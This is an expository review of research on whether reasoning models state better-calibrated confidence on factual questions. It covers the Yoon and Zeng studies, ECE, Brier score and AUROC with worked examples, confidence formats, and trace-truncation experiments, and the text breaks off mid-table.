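# Whether explicit reasoning makes a language model's stated confidence on factual questions better calibrated

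## Stated confidence and how it is scored

A large language model writes wrong answers to factual questions as fluently as right ones, so a reader who cannot check an answer needs another way to judge how far to rely on it. One easy way is to ask the model to write, next to its answer, how likely that answer is to be right. The number or phrase it writes is its *stated confidence*, which research papers mostly call "verbalized confidence". Stated confidence is useful only if it matches how often the answers are right. For example, about ninety of a hundred answers marked 90% should be right. *Calibration* is the degree of this match.

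Since late 2024 developers have released many models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Going over an answer in this way might make a model's stated confidence more accurate, but two 2025 studies seem to disagree on whether it does. Both compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which reasons at length, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same family and size that does not. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found the reasoning model better calibrated on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found it worse calibrated on SimpleQA, a set of obscure questions that strong models often get wrong. The studies scored calibration with the same formula, but they used different questions and had the models give their confidence in different forms. Judging how much either difference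 matters requires knowing how calibration is measured.

### Reasoning models and their traces

A *reasoning model* has learned to write a long chain of thought, the *reasoning trace*, before its answer. Special tags usually separate the two. An *instruction-tuned model* has learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation, but not to reason at length. It will reason step by step if prompted, but mostly in a few direct steps, whereas a reasoning trace goes through alternatives and returns to earlier ideas. Yoon and colleagues print a trace for the question of which country has the Order of the Elephant as its highest order. The trace starts with Denmark, moves to British and Canadian orders, returns to Denmark, goes on to Sweden and Norway, and ends with Denmark and the words "fairly confident".

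One of the two main ways to produce reasoning models is reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's own attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes the procedure. The model produced 16 outputs for each training question. A rule-based checker compared the final answer with the known solution, or ran the code against test cases. It gave one reward for a correct result and another for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. Training made outputs that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning, but during training the reasoning grew longer and the model began to check its work and try other approaches. The first model trained this way, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9%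 on a mathematics competition. DeepSeek-R1 went through further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, partly to make its reasoning readable and the model helpful in general conversation.

A correct answer on a reasoning task earned the same reward whatever confidence the model would have stated. The tasks came from mathematics, coding and logic, where a program can check the result, rather than from factual recall. Any improvement in calibration on factual questions would therefore be a by-product of this training.

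Distillation fine-tunes a smaller model to reproduce a larger model's finished reasoning traces. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek made the R1-Distill models by fine-tuning existing models of between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 samples selected with DeepSeek-R1, and ran no reinforcement learning on the small models. Zeng and colleagues put the mix at 600,000 long reasoning chains and 200,000 other examples. In this terminology, DeepSeek-R1 is a full-size reasoning model and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a distilled one. Distillation never scores the smaller model's own answers. A phrase such as "I'm pretty sure" in the traces reflects what the larger model could recall, which may well be more than the smaller one can. Some developers also apply reinforcement learning to a distilled model.

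### Asking for a confidence

Having a model state its confidence in words goes back to *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), in which Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to follow each answer with a level such as "90% confidence" or "high confidence". They found that these levels corresponded to well-calibrated probabilities. Later researchers mostly dropped the special training and asked for a confidence level in the prompt.

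Researchers ask models for their confidence in several ways. Zeng and colleagues asked for a best guess with a confidence score from 0% to 100%. In one variant they asked for a probability from 0.0 to 1.0 instead, and in another they let the model answer first and asked for its confidence in a second message. Yoon and colleagues gave the model ten labelled bins to choose from, ranging from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) through "Better than even" (0.5 to 0.6) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). They count an answer in the top bin as 95% confident, so the model cannot report 100% confidence, whereas it can with a free percentage. They also tried the labels without the numbers. Researchers must convert a verbal label into a number before they can score it, so the result depends partly on the scale they choose.

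Stated confidence is easy to confuse with two other signals, one of which is *token probability*. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and from these one can compute how probable an answer's wording was. But probable wording can be false. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word fits its context but the claim is false. Token probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models, while anyone can ask for a stated confidence.

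The other signal is agreement among repeated samples. The researcher puts the same question to the model $M$ times, with some randomness in the generation, and takes as the confidence in an answer $\tilde{Y}$ the share of samples $\hat{Y}_i$ that match it:

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}$$

If seven samples out of ten name Denmark, the confidence in Denmark is 0.7. The method works on any model, but drawing $M$ samples takes $M$ times as much compute as drawing one.

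These signals can give different results within a single model, so a finding about one is weak evidence about another. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked OpenAI models for a percentage and also put each question to them 100 times. The percentages were consistently too high. The frequency of the most common answer was better calibrated, and for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, it roughly equalled the accuracy. Stated confidence has done better than token probability in some comparisons and worse in others. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reports that stated confidence was often better calibrated than token probability in large chat models of the time, though less consistently so in Llama-2-70B-Chat. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compares signals on TriviaQA by their squared error (lower is better).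 For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence scored 0.120, against 0.244 for a method that asks the model whether the answer is correct and uses the token probability of "True". For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, stated confidence scored worse than the token method, at 0.272 against 0.170. A *hidden-state probe*, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right, beat both signals in both models, at 0.103 and 0.110.

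### Calibration, discrimination and three scores

Calibration concerns the level of stated confidence, while *discrimination*, which some papers call "failure prediction", is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the overall level. A model can have either property without the other, and the three usual scores weight them differently.

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) measures calibration alone. One sorts the $n$ answers into $M$ bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

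$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. The score can depend on where the bins begin and end, so Zeng and colleagues, who use ten bins, also compute a version with the same number of answers in every bin. In their main results, the two versions rarely differ by more than 0.02.

The *Brier score* does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

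$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is again better, and the score responds to both calibration and discrimination.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Confidence unrelated to correctness gives 0.5, and ranking every right answer above every wrong one gives 1.

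To illustrate the scores, suppose a model answers ten questions, gets five right, and states its confidence as follows.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

With one bin for each row, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.32. Confidence exceeds accuracy in every row, so the ECE equals the average confidence, 0.82, minus the overall accuracy, 0.50. For the Brier score, each right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 and the wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.8, each right answer adds 0.04 and each wrong one adds 0.64. At 0.7, each wrong answer adds 0.49. The total is 3.18, and dividing by the ten answers gives 0.318. For AUROC, pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 pairs and the same confidence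 in 7. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (16 + 3.5) / 25 = 0.78.

If the model lowers its stated confidence by 0.3 on every answer, so that 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 become 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the ECE drops to 0.14 and the Brier score to 0.216. The AUROC stays at 0.78 because the order of the answers has not changed. The model is less overconfident but no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A more extreme change would be to have it state 0.5 every time.

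| Stated confidences | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.318 | 0.78 |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.216 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0.00 | 0.250 | 0.50 |

Stating a constant 0.5 gives a perfect ECE but doesn't help the user decide which answers to doubt. The Brier score reflects this, worsening from 0.216 to 0.250. Something close to this happens with real models. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It got 93.6% of them right and stated 100% confidence on all of them, for an ECE of only 0.064.

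The wording of the request can also affect these scores. Yoon and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned model EXAONE-3.5 on TriviaQA and measured an ECE of 0.130 with the labelled bins, 0.116 with labels alone and 0.163 with a bare number, while accuracy barely changed. Bare numbers generally worsened calibration in their tests, including for reasoning models. *Just Ask for Calibration* found that numbers worked as well as words or better, so the best format seems to depend on the model and the prompt. Small differences in ECE between studies that used different formats do not mean much.

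### The question sets

The studies of factual recall ask short questions that each have a single answer, and the model must answer from memory, without a search tool. The question sets differ mainly in how widely known the facts are.

TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain the more common facts. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) gathered about 95,000 questions for *TriviaQA* from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. A typical question asks which politician won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2009. NonambigQA consists of questions that people typed into Google search, without the ambiguous ones. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) found that more than half of such search questions allow several answers. For example, the first Harry Potter film "came out" on one date at its London premiere and on another in cinemas. Calibration studies leave out ambiguous questions so that the remaining uncertainty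 is about the fact and not the meaning of the question, as *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) explains.

SimpleQA has 4,326 questions written by people. To make the set hard, Wei and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a plain "I don't know" counts as not attempted. Zeng and colleagues compute calibration on SimpleQA from attempted questions only. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) introduces a cleaned version of 1,000 questions under the same name, with wrong labels and near-duplicates removed. The original had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, for example. The cleaned version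 also leaves out questions that several leading models all answered correctly, which keeps it difficult.

EntityQuestions and PopQA use template-generated questions about subjects ranging from famous to very obscure. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) built EntityQuestions from 24 kinds of fact in the database Wikidata, with up to 1,000 facts of each kind and questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?". *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, which has about 14,000 questions over 16 kinds of fact and records how many Wikipedia page views each subject gets. That count predicts difficulty fairly well. A version of GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects.

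### Overconfidence before reasoning models

Before reasoning models appeared, studies generally found that language models' stated confidence was too high. Xiong and colleagues tested five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on eight sets of arithmetic, commonsense, legal and other questions. The stated figures were mostly between 80% and 100% and typically multiples of five. The researchers think the models may have picked up this pattern from the way people talk about confidence. More capable models did better, with average ECE falling from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4. Discrimination improved much less, from an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.63, which is still not far from guessing. Few of these questions tested the recall of obscure facts, but newer models were also overconfident on SimpleQA a year later.

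When a model's stated confidences all fall in a narrow, high range, how well calibrated they look depends on how hard the questions are for the model. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), a thesis that tested GPT-3.5 and the open model Vicuna, concludes that such confidences can be well calibrated only on question sets that are easy for the model, and nobody knows beforehand which sets those are.

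*Just Ask for Calibration* reports that step-by-step prompting did not improve the calibration of stated confidence. Xiong and colleagues found lower ECE with it on some tasks, but there accuracy rose toward the stated confidence, which stayed between 80% and 100%.

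## Reasoning and non-reasoning models compared on commoner facts

Prompting older models to think step by step did little to improve the calibration of their stated confidence, but training a model to reason at length might do more. Yoon and colleagues ran the broadest test of this on fairly well-known facts. Using open models with about 32 billion parameters, they compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts. They compared R1-Distill-Qwen, QwQ and OR1-Preview with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, GLM-Z1 with GLM-4, and EXAONE-Deep with EXAONE-3.5. For the sixth, Qwen3, they compared the model's thinking and non-thinking modes.

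Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA test recall. The other four are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two collections of hard multiple-choice questions from academic subjects. Every model received the same instructions to reason to an answer, assess how much confidence it deserves, and pick one of the ten labelled bins. The non-reasoning models therefore also wrote some short, direct step-by-step reasoning.

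Reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 settings, including all 12 on recall. A setting is one reasoning model on one question set. The figures for each pair on the recall sets are below (lower ECE and higher AUROC are better).

| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.720 |
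| R1-Distill-Qwen | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| GLM-4 | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.675 | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.777 | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 | 71.5% | 0.130 | 0.749 | 51.1% | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep | 68.7% | 0.104 | 0.763 | 45.2% | 0.288 | 0.743 |
| Qwen3, non-thinking | 71.1% | 0.207 | 0.650 | 51.1% | 0.403 | 0.572 |
| Qwen3, thinking | 76.8% | 0.063 | 0.807 | 53.5% | 0.226 | 0.757 |

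The size of the gain varies a lot between models. EXAONE-Deep is only slightly better than EXAONE-3.5, while Qwen3's thinking mode cuts the ECE on TriviaQA by more than two thirds. Qwen3's gain is so large partly because its non-thinking mode has the worst scores in the table. Its thinking mode scores close to the other reasoning models.

On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct chose the 85% or 95% bin for more than four in five questions. R1-Distill-Qwen used more of the scale, and its stated confidence was close to its accuracy when above 60%, but it rarely went below 55%. This does little harm to its calibration on TriviaQA, where it gets almost three quarters of the questions right. On NonambigQA, it gets only about half right, and its ECE is more than four times as high as on TriviaQA.

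R1-Distill-Qwen is a distilled model, yet it has the lowest ECE of the three reasoning models in the Qwen2.5 group on both recall sets. On TriviaQA it scored 0.042, against 0.052 for OR1-Preview and 0.063 for QwQ, which was trained with reinforcement learning. QwQ was somewhat better at discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.807. These results show that a distilled model can be well calibrated. If the same model is poorly calibrated on SimpleQA, the questions or the confidence format must be part of the reason.

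### Why similar accuracy matters

As with step-by-step prompting in older models, ECE can fall just because accuracy rises toward an unchanged stated confidence. If a model's stated confidence is always 90%, its ECE is 0.30 when it gets 60% of the questions right and 0.10 when reasoning raises that to 80%, but its stated confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Reasoning raises accuracy sharply on mathematics problems, so it is hard to separate this effect from a real change in stated confidence there.

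Yoon and colleagues chose the two recall sets because reasoning does little to help a model remember a fact, so accuracy within a pair stays similar. Qwen2.5-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen differ in accuracy by less than three percentage points on both sets. The GLM pair provides stronger evidence on NonambigQA that reasoning improves calibration. GLM-Z1 had a lower ECE than GLM-4 even though it was seven points less accurate, and lower accuracy would raise the ECE of an overconfident model.

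Adding a model's accuracy to its ECE gives a rough estimate of its average stated confidence. The estimate is exact if the model is overconfident in every bin. On NonambigQA, it is about 81% for Qwen2.5-Instruct and 69% for R1-Distill-Qwen. For the GLM pair, it is 89% for the non-reasoning model and 78% for the reasoning model. The reasoning model's stated confidence is about 11 or 12 points lower in each pair, but still far above its accuracy of 49% or 57%.

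The multiple-choice sets are weaker evidence. On the mathematical part of SuperGPQA, for example, R1-Distill-Qwen got 59.2% right and Qwen2.5-Instruct got 48.5%, so some of the improvement in calibration there comes from better answers. All three exceptions to the main result are also on these sets. AUROC was lower for GLM-Z1 than for GLM-4 on both mathematical parts, and lower for EXAONE-Deep than for EXAONE-3.5 on the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA.

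Yoon and colleagues traced these exceptions to the answer options. A non-reasoning model tended to state 95% confidence when the answer it had worked out was listed, and 85% when that answer was missing and it chose the nearest option instead. Its AUROC rose because it lowered its confidence when the missing answer signalled an error. Open questions like those in TriviaQA have no options to check an answer against.

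The count of 33 also depends on the choice of scores. The main results for the multiple-choice sets include the Brier score and AUROC, and the full results add ECE. On the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill-Qwen had a worse ECE than Qwen2.5-Instruct (0.105 against 0.094), although it was almost twelve points more accurate. Requiring a better ECE as well would lower the count to 32.

### Identical results for two models

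In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode have the same accuracy, ECE, Brier score and AUROC to three decimals on all six question sets, 24 figures in all. Two separately trained models would hardly match this closely by chance, so one row is probably a copy of the other. In the NeurIPS 2025 abstract, Yoon and colleagues still report that the reasoning model does better in 33 of 36 settings. Without the duplicate, it would do better in 27 of 30, so the overall result would still hold.

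The Qwen3 comparison matters more than the others because it is the only one in which both sides have the same weights. Yoon and colleagues also tested Qwen3 with other confidence formats, and there they reported separate results for the thinking mode. When the model stated its confidence in verbal labels instead of numbers, thinking lowered ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA. AUROC rose from 0.673 to 0.778 on TriviaQA and from 0.600 to 0.710 on NonambigQA. Accuracy was 2.5 points higher on TriviaQA and almost unchanged on NonambigQA. These gains are smaller than those in the main table but still large, and they cannot be the result of a copied row.

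In the same tests, Qwen3's thinking mode got 74.2% of the TriviaQA questions right in both of the other formats, compared with 76.8% in the main table. The duplicated row may therefore belong to QwQ, though other models' accuracy also shifts by a point or two between formats.

### Forced self-assessment and other prompts

R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and GLM-Z1 rarely assessed their own confidence inside the reasoning trace, although they were instructed to. When Yoon and colleagues read 100 of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces, they found explicit reasoning about confidence in only four. To get these models to assess their confidence, the researchers stopped the trace just before its end, added a sentence that starts "Okay, now let's assess my overall thinking process", and let the model continue.

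This gave three of the reasoning models a second pass, which could have been an unfair advantage. To check, the researchers also gave the non-reasoning models two turns, one for the answer and one for the confidence. The extra turn did not help them much. On TriviaQA, ECE worsened from 0.129 to 0.135 for Qwen2.5-Instruct and from 0.084 to 0.150 for GLM-4, while it improved slightly for EXAONE-3.5, from 0.130 to 0.118.

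The opposite check is to remove the forced passage from R1-Distill-Qwen. Without it, the model's ECE was 0.063 on TriviaQA and 0.187 on NonambigQA, still well below Qwen2.5-Instruct's 0.129 and 0.297. But its AUROC fell to 0.763 and 0.718, marginally below Qwen2.5-Instruct's 0.769 and 0.720. For this pair, the reasoning model's small advantage in discrimination depends on the forced passage, but its better calibration does not.

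Yoon and colleagues also tested the non-reasoning models with two prompting methods from earlier research. In one, the model proposes four candidate answers with a confidence for each, and the one with the highest confidence is taken as its answer. In the other, it splits its reasoning into four steps and states a confidence after each. The second method lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-Instruct to 0.107 on TriviaQA and 0.278 on NonambigQA, but its reasoning counterpart was still better calibrated. With the same method, EXAONE-3.5 reached an ECE of 0.269 on NonambigQA, lower than EXAONE-Deep's 0.288. The paper's statement that reasoning models "still consistently outperform" the others is therefore a little too strong, although EXAONE-Deep still had the higher AUROC in this comparison.

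Chance is less of a concern, at least for calibration. The researchers drew five fresh samples of 1,000 questions from each recall set for the Qwen2.5 pair. On TriviaQA, the average ECE was 0.100 (standard deviation 0.017) for Qwen2.5-Instruct and 0.051 (0.014) for R1-Distill-Qwen. On NonambigQA, it was 0.306 (0.007) and 0.223 (0.021). The differences in AUROC were only about 0.015 on TriviaQA and 0.018 on NonambigQA, and the TriviaQA difference was smaller than the standard deviations.

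The main experiments always took the model's most probable next token, but developers usually recommend some randomness for reasoning models. With the recommended setting, R1-Distill-Qwen kept its lower ECE (0.070 and 0.194), but its AUROC again fell just below that of Qwen2.5-Instruct. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the non-reasoning model's confidence falling mostly into two bins, which they think favours it on AUROC. The results for this pair are evidence that reasoning brings the level of confidence closer to actual accuracy, but hardly any evidence that it helps confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. The GLM and Qwen3 comparisons show clear gains in both.

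### Bins, labels and bare numbers

The confidence format makes a bigger difference than any of these prompts. Yoon and colleagues repeated the recall tests with labels alone and with numbers alone. The ECE on NonambigQA changed as follows, with the non-reasoning model first in each cell and the reasoning model second.

| Pair | Labelled bins | Labels only | Bare number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct / R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.297 / 0.195 | 0.259 / 0.219 | 0.374 / 0.380 |
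| GLM-4 / GLM-Z1 | 0.246 / 0.209 | 0.222 / 0.143 | 0.217 / 0.306 |
| EXAONE-3.5 / EXAONE-Deep | 0.302 / 0.288 | 0.295 / 0.302 | 0.357 / 0.330 |
| Qwen3 non-thinking / thinking | 0.403 / 0.226 | 0.370 / 0.246 | 0.379 / 0.380 |

With labels alone, the reasoning model has the lower ECE in three of the four pairs. With numbers alone, it is better only in the EXAONE pair. The Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 pairs are nearly even, and GLM-Z1 is much worse than GLM-4. On TriviaQA, the reasoning models have a lower ECE with numbers alone in every pair, but the gain for Qwen2.5 shrinks to almost nothing (0.184 with reasoning, 0.195 without).

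The effect was strong for R1-Distill-Qwen. Its ECE on NonambigQA nearly doubled when it gave a bare number instead of choosing a labelled bin, while its accuracy changed by little more than a point. By the same rough calculation as before, its average stated confidence rose from about 0.69 to about 0.86. The model had the same knowledge and the same kind of reasoning trace in both cases. Seeing a list of ten bins may make the model more likely to choose modest options such as "Better than even", while with a free choice it may default to the high round numbers that language models tend to write. The bins also cap confidence at 95%. Neither explanation accounts for GLM-4, whose ECE on this set was slightly better with a bare number than with bins.

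The reasoning models were nevertheless better at separating right answers from wrong ones when they gave bare numbers. Their AUROC was higher in all four pairs and on both recall sets, by 0.05 to 0.15. On NonambigQA, R1-Distill-Qwen reached 0.770 against 0.672 for Qwen2.5-Instruct, a far larger advantage than it had with bins. Its numbers were consistently too high, but a user could correct such numbers by scaling them down, using some questions with known answers to work out by how much.

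The claim that reasoning improves calibration on more common facts holds well when models state their confidence using labelled bins, but only partly when they give a bare number. This matters for the disagreement over SimpleQA, because Zeng and colleagues asked for a bare percentage there. Even on the easier questions of NonambigQA, asking for a bare number removed most of the ECE advantage that Yoon and colleagues had found for reasoning models.

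### Model size and a wider range of models

Since all of these models have about 32 billion parameters, Yoon and colleagues also compared reasoning and non-reasoning models of other sizes. They found that the reasoning models' advantage, measured by the relative change in Brier score on NonambigQA, grows with size. They consider this encouraging for future models. But the trend comes from a single question set, and the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as stated confidence.

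Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) also examined model size in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They tested 80 models, from 0.6 to 671 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro, whose 12,032 questions range from mathematics to law and history. The models gave a short explanation, an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The tests included Qwen3 at six sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, in both non-thinking and thinking modes. Each cell below lists the non-thinking result first.

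| Qwen3 size | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 24.8% / 41.5% | 0.663 / 0.556 | 0.526 / 0.519 |
| 1.7B | 39.9% / 69.5% | 0.499 / 0.249 | 0.584 / 0.686 |
| 4B | 52.9% / 76.6% | 0.370 / 0.165 | 0.691 / 0.783 |
| 8B | 58.7% / 84.0% | 0.320 / 0.073 | 0.712 / 0.764 |
| 14B | 63.2% / 82.9% | 0.266 / 0.096 | 0.704 / 0.750 |
| 32B | 69.7% / 84.1% | 0.228 / 0.099 | 0.689 / 0.733 |

With or without thinking, the smallest model's stated confidence is close to useless, with an AUROC barely above guessing, even though thinking makes the model considerably more accurate. From 1.7 billion parameters upward, thinking improves both ECE and AUROC, but the gains do not keep growing with size. The ECE falls most at 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and the gain in AUROC is largest at 1.7 billion and smallest at 32 billion. These results are a reason not to extend the trend on NonambigQA to every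 task, though they do not contradict it outright, since the two studies used different questions and scores.

The drop in ECE is weaker support for reasoning than it looks, because the models appear to have stated about the same confidence while their answers improved. At every size, accuracy rose by more than the ECE fell. At 8 billion parameters, for example, accuracy rose by 25.3 points and the ECE fell by 0.247, or 24.7 points. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average stated confidence was between 0.90 and 0.93 without thinking and between 0.91 and 0.97 with it. The full-size DeepSeek models show the same pattern. The reasoning version was 6.2 points more accurate than the chat version, and its ECE was 0.057 lower.

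Tao and colleagues conclude that reasoning mode improves confidence estimates without needing higher accuracy, and point out that Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters matches the ECE of the much larger GPT-4.1 when in reasoning mode. But the two models have similar accuracy, at 76.6% and 79.1%, so we would expect similar ECEs if both state high confidence most of the time. The rise in AUROC is better evidence for their conclusion, because a model cannot raise its AUROC just by getting more answers right at the same confidence.

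Missing answers add some uncertainty to all of these figures. On average, Tao and colleagues dropped 17% of responses because they could not extract an answer or a confidence from them. The smallest Qwen3 model produced up to 5,000 unusable responses. Reasoning models in particular sometimes ran out of tokens before finishing. If this happened mostly on hard questions, leaving out the unfinished responses made the thinking modes look more accurate, and hence better calibrated, than they were.

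A more recent comparison shows that thinking can also make calibration worse. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) tested the thinking and instruction-tuned versions of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as graders of written answers. On complex chemistry explanations, the thinking version was 5.8 points more accurate and had a lower ECE (0.142 against 0.197). On two sets of short answers, its ECE was higher (0.161 against 0.126, and 0.198 against 0.132). The paper suggests that a model reasoning at length sometimes misses simple cues and becomes overconfident. Grading differs from recall because the answer is already on the page, but the result shows that a reasoning model is not always better calibrated than a non-reasoning model from the same family.

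Tao and colleagues also found differences between subjects. The 80 models discriminated better in mathematics, physics, biology and health than in law, history, philosophy and psychology, with an average AUROC more than 10% higher. This result is based mainly on a second model's scores for the hedging in the models' explanations, but Tao and colleagues report the same pattern for the stated confidence numbers. Their division into "reasoning" and "knowledge" subjects is debatable, since biology and health also require a good deal of recall. Still, Yoon and colleagues found a similar gap in their multiple-choice tests. R1-Distill-Qwen had an AUROC of 0.842 on the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro and 0.654 on the rest, while Qwen2.5-Instruct had 0.806 and 0.636.

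In mathematics, a model can check its work and detect a failed calculation. When it recalls a legal rule or a date, it can often check the answer only against other things it has learned. It usually has some related knowledge for more common facts, such as those in TriviaQA, but may have very little for obscure ones.

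## How a reasoning trace changes the stated number

A model writes its stated confidence one token at a time, like all its text, and each token depends on the text before it. In a reasoning model, that earlier text includes the trace, where the model recalls candidate answers, compares them with other things it has learned, and notes reasons for or against them. The trace can therefore change the stated confidence even when the answer stays the same.

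Yoon and colleagues follow this process in a trace by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The question is which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. The model lists Solon, Cleisthenes and Pericles. It sets Solon aside because it connects him with a council of 400, then states that Cleisthenes created the council of 500. It notes that Pericles "came later" and rejects him. It answers Cleisthenes, and writes that it is "pretty confident" and doesn't think it is mixing up any details.

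The researchers cut this trace after every token and had the model give its answer and confidence at each point. The answer was always Cleisthenes, but the confidence changed. It rose when the trace stated that Cleisthenes had created the council, fell when Pericles came up, and rose again when Pericles was ruled out. It was highest during the closing remarks.

Two explanations fit this pattern. Going through alternatives may bring out more of what the model has learned, so that the number reflects real uncertainty about the answer. Or the model may infer the number from the wording of the trace, giving a high figure after "pretty confident" and a lower one after "I'm not sure". Both can be true, since the hedges may themselves come from real uncertainty. The difference matters most when a model writes confidently about something it has made up, because if the wording sets the number, the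 stated confidence will also be high.

### Cutting traces at each tenth

Yoon and colleagues tested whether the council of 500 trace is typical by cutting traces from TriviaQA and NonambigQA at every 10% of their length, from 0% to 100%. At each of these eleven points, they had the model answer and state its confidence. They then fitted a straight line to each score across the eleven points.

The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily over the trace. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE fell by about 0.007 with each tenth of the trace, and its AUROC rose by 0.008. GLM-Z1's ECE fell by 0.016 and its AUROC rose by 0.026. Nearly all of these trends were statistically significant, though Qwen3's fall in ECE was not. The non-reasoning models mostly showed no clear trend, and some got worse. Qwen2.5-Instruct's ECE rose by 0.004 per tenth on TriviaQA. On NonambigQA, the non-reasoning models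 had their best Brier scores before they had written any reasoning.

Some of the improvement comes from more accurate answers. GLM-Z1's accuracy on TriviaQA rose by 0.9 percentage points per tenth of the trace, which could explain more than half of the fall in its ECE. For R1-Distill-Qwen, accuracy rose too little to explain most of the fall, so most of it must have come from lower stated confidence. Compared with no trace, the full trace raised its accuracy on TriviaQA by 3 points and lowered its ECE from 0.150 to 0.042. On NonambigQA, accuracy rose by 3.4 points and ECE fell from 0.359 to 0.195.

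Without a trace, R1-Distill-Qwen was worse calibrated than Qwen2.5-Instruct on both sets, so fine-tuning on reasoning traces had improved calibration only when the model wrote a trace. Reasoning models are rarely trained to answer immediately, so their scores without a trace may be unfairly low. This concern applies less to Qwen3, whose non-thinking mode is an intended way to use the model and was also much worse calibrated than its thinking mode.

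### Removing parts of the trace

Yoon and colleagues then tested which parts of the trace matter. They had R1-Distill-Qwen answer from edited versions of its own traces. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did most of the editing.

In one version, GPT-4.1 removed expressions of doubt and confidence but kept every step of the reasoning, including each "Wait". In the Order of the Elephant trace, "I'm pretty sure it's a Danish order, but I'm not 100% certain" became "It is a Danish order." In a second version, GPT-4.1 kept only what supported the final answer, so it cut the British, Canadian, Swedish and Norwegian orders from the same trace and left only the reasoning that led to Denmark. The researchers checked 100 examples of each version, and 91 of the first and all of the second met their criteria.

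| Trace given to the model | TriviaQA ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without forced self-assessment | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
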